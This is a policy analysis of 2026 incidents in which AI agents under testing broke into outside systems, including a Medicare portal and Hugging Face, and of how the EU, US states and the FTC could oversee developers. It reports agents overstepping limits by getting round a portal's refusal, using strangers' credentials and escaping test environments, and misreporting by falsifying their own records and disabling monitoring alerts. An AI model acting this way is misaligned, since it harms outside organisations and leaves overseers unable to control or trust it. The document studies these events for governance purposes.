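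A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. That is too harsh, given that OpenAI twice extended the visit and supplied the data that exposed gaps in its first selection. But the complaint about scope is right, because the investigation left out the questions a government would most want answered, such as whether OpenAI should have stopped the tests in June.

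### The Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its records of past training and testing for other misbehaviour. It found that on 18 June an agent researching medical spending had broken into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. After the portal refused its requests, the agent found a way around the refusal, read non-public files and created a small test file on the server. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that the break-in happened while OpenAI was training its models.

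The harm was small. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records, and Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The delay was much worse. According to documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but the company did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. (The 84 days count from 18 June. In Australian time the breach happened early on the 19th, which makes it 83.)

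OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, opened it almost 36 hours later. The warning reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after it arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay when he announced the breach. He also said that investigators would ask why the government's own systems had not detected it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

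Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later travelled to Sydney to answer questions from a parliamentary inquiry. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he admitted the company's response "was not good enough" and that OpenAI "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner". OpenAI had waited because it wanted more facts, and Kwon said it had learned to warn people even with partial information. By then the company had confirmed that its agents had accessed data within at least five Australian government websites, and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about misbehaving agents.

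### Who found out first

Anthropic and Google had incidents too. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the breaches happened during misconfigured tests dating back to April. The Ukrainian outlet bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* reports that Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during a cyber test in May. It calls this the first known case of its kind, although Anthropic's earliest incidents seem to be older.

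| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the company knew | When others learned of it | Who discovered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: models breach three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Unclear |
| Google: Gemini enters three companies' systems | May | Unclear | By late September | Unclear |
| OpenAI: agents in training reach the internet and use strangers' credentials | 26 May | Partly, around 26 May | August | OpenAI staff |
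| OpenAI: agent breaks into Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | Government on 10 September, public on 24 September | OpenAI, in a search of old records |
| OpenAI: agents take over an internal server | 26 June | Alert on 27 June, takeover confirmed on 5 July | Software maker told of the flaw on 6 July, public in August | OpenAI's monitoring |
| OpenAI: agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Breach public on 16 July, OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face |

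OpenAI has the most entries, but this does not show that its models are the most dangerous, because it also published an unusually detailed account and searched a huge number of old records. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had found no cases involving the country's government websites, which is reassuring only to the extent that its search was as thorough as OpenAI's.

### What testing before release misses

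When the Trump administration approved the broad release of GPT-5.6 on 8 July, OpenAI was already running the tests that led to the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models being tested. A review before release can cover only the model that the company wants to sell, in the form it submits. Officials learn nothing from it about a research model that will never go on sale, or about what copies of the approved model are doing inside the company with their filters off.

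When OpenAI later reviewed the research model's written reasoning from one training run, it found that serious unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply as training went on. Anyone checking for this at the time could have seen the increase before the July tests began. Governments can get this kind of evidence in several ways.

The least demanding option is a duty to report incidents within a fixed time, which some American state laws already impose. If Australia had required a report within 72 hours, counted from 12 August, it would have heard about the Medicare breach by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. But no deadline would have produced a report in June, because OpenAI did not yet know about the breach. A company that doesn't search its records won't find incidents to report, so the duty needs to come with a requirement to monitor agents and keep the logs.

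A law that defines an incident as harm outside the company would probably not have covered the alert of 27 June, which involved no known victim outside OpenAI. A law that covers near misses would include it, but would also produce many trivial reports and some mistaken ones. Somebody competent also has to read the reports, as the Medicare email showed. Early reports will sometimes describe unrepaired flaws, which makes them dangerous if they leak.

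Access to logs would let a government check whether a company's account is complete, but the volume of data makes this difficult. The week before Kwon appeared at the Australian inquiry, OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, according to Information Age. At that rate, the American testing centre's $10 million annual budget would last less than three weeks. A government would have to examine random samples, as the METR and Redwood team did with messages, or make the developer run searches that officials specify. It would also have to protect the logs, because they would contain trade secrets and, in cases like this one, stolen credentials.

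Placing inspectors inside the company during training could be the most effective of these measures. It is the only one that could have directly affected the decisions of 27 June and 7 July, because inspectors could see alerts as they arrived and ask why a test was continuing. It also has the greatest drawbacks. Few people have the skills, and they would work close to a company's most valuable secrets. If they had the power to pause a run, a false alarm could leave expensive computers idle. Inspectors might also miss or misjudge a problem. OpenAI's own responders saw the message board and let the run continue, and AISI took three days to notice that agents in its own live-internet test were misbehaving. Some developers have since agreed to host permanent outside evaluators, but on terms that the developers can influence.

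After a serious incident, a government could also send in investigators with legal powers. The LessWrong commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American plane crash, required by law if companies refuse it. METR has called for investigators to also examine whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes would work. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. That is slow for a company that changes its models constantly, but investigators could publish a short factual report first.

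### The companies' own disclosures and pauses

Opponents of new duties can reply that OpenAI did much of this without them. It announced its role in the Hugging Face attack within a day of discovering it. It published the embarrassing decision of 27 June, which outsiders would have struggled to uncover. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not reported it. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it, and in September it halted training of its most powerful models. There is no sign that a government ordered either step. A badly designed law could even discourage companies from looking for incidents.

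This is a serious argument, and it is strongest in the Medicare case. It is weaker in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI had little choice but to disclose. Hugging Face had already announced the breach and had found the address of OpenAI's server during its investigation, so it would probably have identified the attacker soon. No outsider was in a position to reveal the events of May and June, and they stayed private until August.

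The pauses also came late. OpenAI suspended several tests around 5 July and resumed cyber testing on the 7th, before the responsible leaders understood the problem. It stopped training the research model 12 days after the attack ended. In each case OpenAI alone decided when to stop and what had to change before it resumed, and nobody outside the company could check whether the fixes were good enough. A short review by an independent expert on 6 July might have made a difference.

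Kwon's explanation for the Medicare delay is a good argument for a deadline, because a company that wants more facts can always find a reason to wait another week, even when it means well. OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome mandatory reporting, which the Australian government is considering as it prepares AI safety legislation for 2027. Such a law could punish late reports much more heavily than the incidents themselves, so that companies still have an incentive to look for incidents.

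## The European Union's power to demand access

The European Union adopted an AI safety law, the AI Act, in 2024. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand information about a model, order access to it, require changes and fine its developer. By early December, demanding information was the only one of these powers it was known to have used against model developers.

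The Act's rules for "general-purpose" models apply to those on the European market, wherever the developer is based. The strictest duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk", normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers these developers must address, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules, while national authorities enforce much of the rest of the Act.

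### From a question to a fine

The European Commission publishes the current text of *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*, which cover the steps from a request for information to a fine.

| Article | Power | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and other information | The Commission needs them to check whether the developer is complying |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, with access to it | The information was insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk |
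| 93 | Require measures, up to withdrawing the model from the market | The measure is necessary and appropriate; an order to reduce a systemic risk also needs an evaluation that raised serious concern |
| 101 | Fine the developer | The developer intentionally or negligently broke the rules, withheld information or gave misleading answers, ignored a required measure, or refused access |

The Commission can evaluate a model for systemic risk without first showing that the developer's documents were insufficient, for example after an alert from its scientific panel of outside experts. It also doesn't have to test a model before fining the developer for breaking a safety duty.

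It is harder for the Commission to order a developer to make a model safer. Its general power to order compliance covers Articles 53 and 54, on documentation, copyright and legal representatives, but not Article 55, which contains the safety duties. The Commission can demand better safeguards only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 sets no such condition for restricting or withdrawing a model, though a court would probably expect good evidence for such a drastic step.

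The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million, or about 11 days' revenue. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. If the larger company's turnover had tripled to €60 billion since the year used in the calculation, the maximum would still be €600 million, which is only 1% of its current revenue. (The fines of up to 7% mentioned in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* are for other kinds of violation.)

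*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. A developer has at least 21 days to answer the European Commission's preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission generally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. This period restarts whenever the Commission takes a further step in the investigation, up to a limit of ten years. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

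In an emergency, if there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. None of the four articles mentions such interim measures, so a developer might argue in court that the implementing regulation exceeds what the Act allows.

### What access the Commission can order

Article 92 mentions access through APIs, the interfaces that let one program send requests to another, and through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The implementing regulation specifies that the Commission can ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and access to inspect and change the state of the system while it runs. The Commission can demand every level of access that the developer gives its own employees, if this is appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation.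 That goes beyond ordinary white-box access. In the Hugging Face investigation, by contrast, METR and Redwood Research could not run the main model.

The Commission can also make a developer switch off any logging of what the testers do. This prevents the company from learning the test questions and training its model to answer them. But if someone later leaked the weights, the missing logs would make the leak harder to trace. Developers have reason to worry about this, even though the regulation requires outside experts to keep what they see confidential and maintain proper security.

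The AI Office can do the testing itself or appoint independent experts, either from the scientific panel or through an open call. When judging an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months, but the regulation does not automatically disqualify experts who have had such contracts. This is sensible, because many of the best private testers have recently worked with the companies they would be judging, and a strict ban would leave the Commission with few candidates.

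### How the Code of Practice makes a framework checkable

The Act's safety duties are fairly general. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, written by independent experts, that describes in detail how a developer can meet them. Its safety and security chapter is the one that matters for frontier models. A company that signs it agrees to:

1. write a safety framework with measurable limits, fixed in advance, on the risk it will accept;
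2. test its models against those limits, normally with independent outside evaluators as well as its own staff;
3. release a model only if every risk is within the limits;
4. send the AI Office its framework, and a report on each model that justifies the release;
5. track and report serious incidents.

Suppose Larkfield, the fictional company, signs the chapter and sets its limit at breaking into three of the ten practice networks. It sends the AI Office a report in which its new model broke into two. The office can demand the test records under Article 91, and might find that the model was given only an hour on each network. If it is not satisfied, it can order access under Article 92 and run longer tests. Suppose those tests show the model breaking into four networks. Larkfield would then have to explain how releasing a model over the company's own limit fit with its legal duty to reduce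 systemic risk.

The office might not need to show that the model was dangerous. If Larkfield had counted four in a longer test but left this out of its answer, the Commission could fine it for supplying incomplete information. This is a big advantage over a voluntary scheme, where a company can usually mislead a tester without breaking any rule about testing.

The Code has weaknesses. Larkfield chooses how much risk is acceptable, so it could have set its limit at eight networks and passed easily. It can skip outside evaluation if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. The Commission cannot fine a company just for breaking the Code, so it would have to prove a breach of the Act. Companies have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only in some cases, so the public will often be unable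 to check them.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and the large Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Code does go beyond the Act in requiring outside evaluators, which Article 55 does not explicitly require.

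A company that refuses to sign the Code is still bound by the Act. Meta has the same legal duties as OpenAI but has to show in some other way that it meets them. It also gives up a possible advantage if it is fined, because the Commission has to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount. However, the Commission may find it harder to prove a breach by a company that has never agreed to specific limits, because it would have to argue from the Act's more general wording.

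### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission heard about the summer's incidents before its new powers began. Its officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told it about their incidents before announcing them, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI can't have given much warning, because it discovered its role in the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and announced it the next day. The Commission still fared much better than the Australian government, which waited 84 days to hear about the Medicare breach.

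The first formal requests for information followed in late August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date seems more likely, since Mätzler represents developers in dealings with the office and the 29th was a Saturday. The office called its letter a "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that a company may decline to answer a simple request about other AI systems under the Act, but Article 91 obliges the developer of a general-purpose model to reply.

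Some of the requests went to developers of the most advanced models and dealt with security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of released models. Mondaq reports that another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. These companies had to provide the summaries and explain how they were complying with EU copyright rules. Most of the early requests therefore had little to do with dangerous capabilities.

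The Commission then began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. The office wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European organisations, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the office received the replies on 24 November, more than four months after the attack on Hugging Face.

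On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. There was no public sign of a compulsory evaluation, a required measure or a fine.

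Four months is slow compared with the American government, which forced Anthropic's models off the market within hours, but it is not long for an investigation that could end in a fine of hundreds of millions of euros. The Commission also has to state its reasons and hear the company's reply, whereas the American government published no standard for its order and gave little explanation. The delay would be harder to defend if the Commission believed similar incidents were still likely, since it can impose interim measures in urgent cases.

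### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

The main legal objection is that the Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. The incidents happened during tests, so lawyers quoted by Constantin argue that they fall outside the Commission's powers. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face also ran on a research model that was never meant for the market.

Some of the Act's supporters read it similarly. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* quotes four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act. They warned that the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". They wanted to close the gap that a developer would rely on, but the Commission will still find it awkward if one of the law's negotiators agrees with its opponents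 about what the law covers.

The Commission rejects this reading. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market. Bloomberg's sources described a related argument that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. Article 55 helps the Commission's case because it requires developers to deal with systemic risks that arise from a model's development as well as from its use.

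The European Commission's older *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also offers some support. It states that a model can count as being on the market when its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Some purely internal uses are exempt, unless the model has systemic risk. This may cover a powerful model that a company uses internally to run its business, but it is less clear that it covers a research model still being tested.

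The Commission's argument looks strongest for models that were already on sale in Europe when they misbehaved. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the July attack, had been widely released on 9 July. If that release included Europe, OpenAI already had duties for the model and would struggle to argue that one copy was exempt because it was being tested. The argument is much harder to make for the research model. Regnier's condition about the internal market would also exclude many warning signs, probably including OpenAI's internal alert of 27 June.

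### Staff and skills

The AI Office had about 125 staff in October 2026, according to The New Indian Express. In July, AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) had reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The office also deals with copyright, training data and some AI systems built on general-purpose models, so the number of people working on frontier safety must be far below 125. Benifei said the staffing was nowhere near enough. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, agreed that the office needed many more people and more technical expertise.

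The office does have outside help from a scientific panel of 60 experts and a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission said in September it was building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models. The office is not known to have published a test of a frontier model that would let outsiders compare its testing skills with AISI's.

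The shortage matters more for the Commission than it would for a purely advisory body. The Commission can order better safeguards only after an evaluation raises a well-founded concern, and the developer can challenge the result in court, where the Commission could lose the case if its test was weak. The right to employee-level access does not solve this problem, because the office would still need people who could find the relevant evidence in a company's enormous records.

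Well-designed requests for information can partly make up for a small staff, because the company has to do the work of answering and risks a fine if its answer is misleading. The Commission claims that its rules have already forced developers to hand over information. Regnier declined to give details, so outsiders cannot judge how useful the information was.

### Models outside the European market

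Unlike Britain, the Commission has a legal right of access that does not depend on a developer's consent. But the right is most useful for models sold in Europe. Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, and could argue that the Act did not apply to it. A developer that wanted to avoid European testers could also keep its most powerful models out of Europe, although it would lose the revenue from European customers.

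The American government can also obstruct the EU's access. The New Indian Express reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the American export control orders, and that an EU official admitted this could happen again. There is no sign that the Commission used its compulsory powers to get the model. If the Commission ordered access that American law prohibited, the developer would probably obey the American government, as it would in a conflict with British law. The Commission could then fine the company or remove the model from the European market, but neither step would let its experts test the model.

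Political pressure could discourage the Commission from using its legal powers even where they are clear. In July it announced a fine of €890 million against Google under the Digital Markets Act. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price". Since almost all the leading developers are American, any serious use of the AI Act will look to his administration like another attack on American business. But the Google fine shows that the Commission is sometimes willing to accept this risk. That fine was larger than the maximum the AI Act allows for an AI developer with a turnover of €20 billion.

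This is why campaigners wanted the Commission to act early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research group, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years". By her timetable, the Commission has until early February 2027 to show developers that it will do more than ask questions. Opening proceedings in December or January would meet that deadline, although a decision on a fine would come much later.

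The Commission could also settle the cases without a fine. Under Article 93, if a company offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the case. OpenAI, for example, could commit to keeping its current monitoring. If it later broke that commitment, the Commission could reopen the case.

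## American state laws and independent auditors

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act, so the nearest equivalents are state laws. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and lets the state penalize them for breaking those frameworks. New York will apply similar rules from January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 will add yearly independent audits from 2028. California and New York do not give officials the right to test models, so enforcement there depends on what companies report and who else can check it.

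### How SB 53 makes a company's own plan binding

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model, or started to, and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the enacted text, under which a large developer must:

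1. publish a safety framework and comply with it;
2. publish a report with each new model it releases, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part;
3. send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months;
4. report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days of discovering them, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
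5. make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework.

A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. It would have to do so by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

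The penalty for each violation depends on its severity, up to a maximum of $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The penalty section, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, covers only large developers. It sets no fine for smaller companies that train frontier models, even if they fail to report incidents or publish basic information about their models as required.

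The framework has to cover ten subjects, including security, internal use and thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the company decides what to promise about each. The company must describe its approach to using outside evaluators, but it doesn't have to use them. It can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Larkfield, the fictional company that promised not to release a model able to break into three practice networks, could raise its limit to eight before a launch and explain the change up to a month later.

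If Larkfield kept its limit at three and released a model that could break into four, it would violate the law. The state might never find out, because its officials would see only Larkfield's own summary of its tests. An employee who had watched a longer test could tell them, and SB 53 protects certain employees who report such dangers. Those employees can sue an employer that retaliates, but only the attorney general can sue over a developer's failure to follow its framework, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

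### The first alleged breach

In February 2026 a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cyber risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company's framework required special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had apparently released the model without them.

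OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the system card. Its tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this kind of autonomy, but OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who read the documents, did not find them ambiguous.

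The ambiguity of its framework may protect OpenAI less than the company hopes. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time, but the law has no such exception for failing to comply with a framework. A court would still have to decide what the framework required, and a company that writes its own rules has many opportunities to word them loosely. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no SB 53 case over the model is publicly known. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law requires so little.

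### Why the Hugging Face attack did not count

The summer's incidents exposed a gap in the duty to report. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, writes that, according to the state, OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury;
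- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The attack is not known to have injured anyone or to have caused anything like $1 billion of damage, so only deception could have made it reportable. METR and Redwood Research found some evidence of deception, since agents had falsified parts of their own records. The law excludes deception in a test designed to produce it, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. It would have been harder to show that the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely.

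A later discovery comes closer to the definition. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress monitoring alerts. The public can't easily find out whether OpenAI filed a report under SB 53, because these reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised information about the reports once a year.

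Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. SB 1047 would have required yearly independent audits from 2026, two years before Illinois.

OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wants the law to require monitoring during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That description would fit the Medicare breach in Australia, which also injured nobody. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* calls the request a reversal because OpenAI opposed "the bill" in 2024. SB 53 did not exist until January 2025, so "the bill" is presumably SB 1047.

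### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes this as the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks. The title page of Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law but does not mention SB 53.

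Under the first law, Bonta argues that OpenAI misled people. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments with strong monitoring, but Bonta says it broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The nuisance claim matters for people who never used ChatGPT or relied on OpenAI's statements about it, because Bonta argues that OpenAI's experiments endanger any computer connected to the internet.

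These are allegations, and at least one detail looks doubtful. The complaint states that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but in OpenAI's August timeline, an internal alert on 19 July led its staff to discover it. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published.

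Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI test its models safely and give up any profits from the practices he objects to. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) adds that he wants monitoring systems, secure testing environments and penalties of $2,500 per violation. SB 53's maximum penalty is much higher, at $1 million, but the total OpenAI would owe depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of a million misled users separately, OpenAI could owe up to $2.5 billion. The testing order could matter more, since it would apply to work inside the company that pre-release tests would not cover.

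California has so far had trouble getting evidence from OpenAI. Attorney General Bonta's office announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). An OpenAI spokesman told CBS News that the company looked forward to providing information (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). In the complaint, Bonta accuses OpenAI of sending blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI did tell his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but he says it refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

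If Bonta is right, the state got much less with a subpoena than METR and Redwood Research got by invitation. A company has good reason to be more open with investigators who cannot sue it. But the invited investigators had to accept OpenAI's limits on what they studied, while a court can eventually order the company to hand over evidence it would rather withhold.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, follows the Californian model closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing amendments with the legislature. The amended terms compare with SB 53 as follows:

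| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who must publish a framework | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The same |
| What the framework describes | The company's approach | How the company handles each risk, in detail |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
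| Usual deadline for a report | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The biggest improvement is probably the new office. Large developers have to file disclosure statements with it and pay for its work, so its funding will be steadier than that of a testing body that relies on yearly appropriations. The shorter deadline of 72 hours will make less difference, because New York uses nearly the same definition of a critical safety incident. If OpenAI had discovered the Medicare breach under New York's rules, it would probably not have had to report it at all.

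The bill that the legislature originally passed would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Negotiations with Hochul removed the ban and cut the penalties by 90%. New York can therefore punish a company for breaking its own framework, but not for releasing a dangerous model that the framework allows.

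Officials in California and New York mostly receive documents that companies write about themselves, but under Illinois's SB 315 an independent auditor will check companies every year. An auditor who could see Larkfield's test records might notice that the model had been given only an hour on each network. The audit's value will depend on how much the auditor can see and who reads the result. A yearly audit is also slow for a company that releases several models a year, because the company could release a model and replace it between audits.

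The federal government opposes all of these laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, and in January 2026 the department set up a task force to do so. It could argue that the laws compel companies to speak, or that differing state rules burden trade between states. Developers can reasonably complain about having to follow different rules in each state, but New York and California reduce the problem considerably by using the same thresholds for size and computing power.

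### When a false safety claim is deception

A developer's safety claims can also violate the Federal Trade Commission Act, a federal law that is not specific to AI and bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose to buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

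Suppose a developer called Larkfield tells business customers that its coding agent has never exceeded its permitted limits in testing, when its records show that it has. A customer could easily choose the agent for that reason, so the claim is probably deceptive under consumer law. The law is harder to apply to a promise that mainly protects people other than the customer. If Larkfield falsely claims that its model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, the claim may not affect the decision of a customer who wants help with spreadsheets. Consumer law can also encourage companies to promise less, since a company that makes no safety claims is unlikely to be held liable for a false one. California's SB 53 partly solves this by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework.

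The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It can obtain an order that governs the company's conduct for years, then seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook agreed to a privacy order that took effect in 2012, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order.

The Facebook order also required an independent firm to assess the company's privacy controls regularly. The accounting firm PwC did so and concluded that the controls were working effectively between early 2015 and early 2017. During that period Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained data on millions of its users. Independent assessments can therefore miss serious problems even when a regulator requires them.

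An FTC official confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had started before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the attack was probably not the original reason for it. Little else about the inquiry is public, not even which statements or practices the FTC is examining. The FTC could obtain internal documents that no customer or voluntary tester would see, but it would use them to judge whether companies treated consumers unfairly, and a model can be very dangerous even if no one has lied about it.

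### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

Accountants, product-testing laboratories and food inspectors already check companies using evidence that the public cannot see. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed a similar profession for frontier AI. Its auditors would examine the risks of deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction. They would check a company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. These audits would be more demanding than those in the White House accord, which need only assess whether controls work as intended.

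The proposal has four assurance levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify:

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Largely information from the company, mainly about a particular system | Recommended starting point for all frontier developers |
| 2 | More non-public information and less of the company's word, covering the company as a whole | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
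| 3 | Fewer assumptions, and evidence from the full range of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

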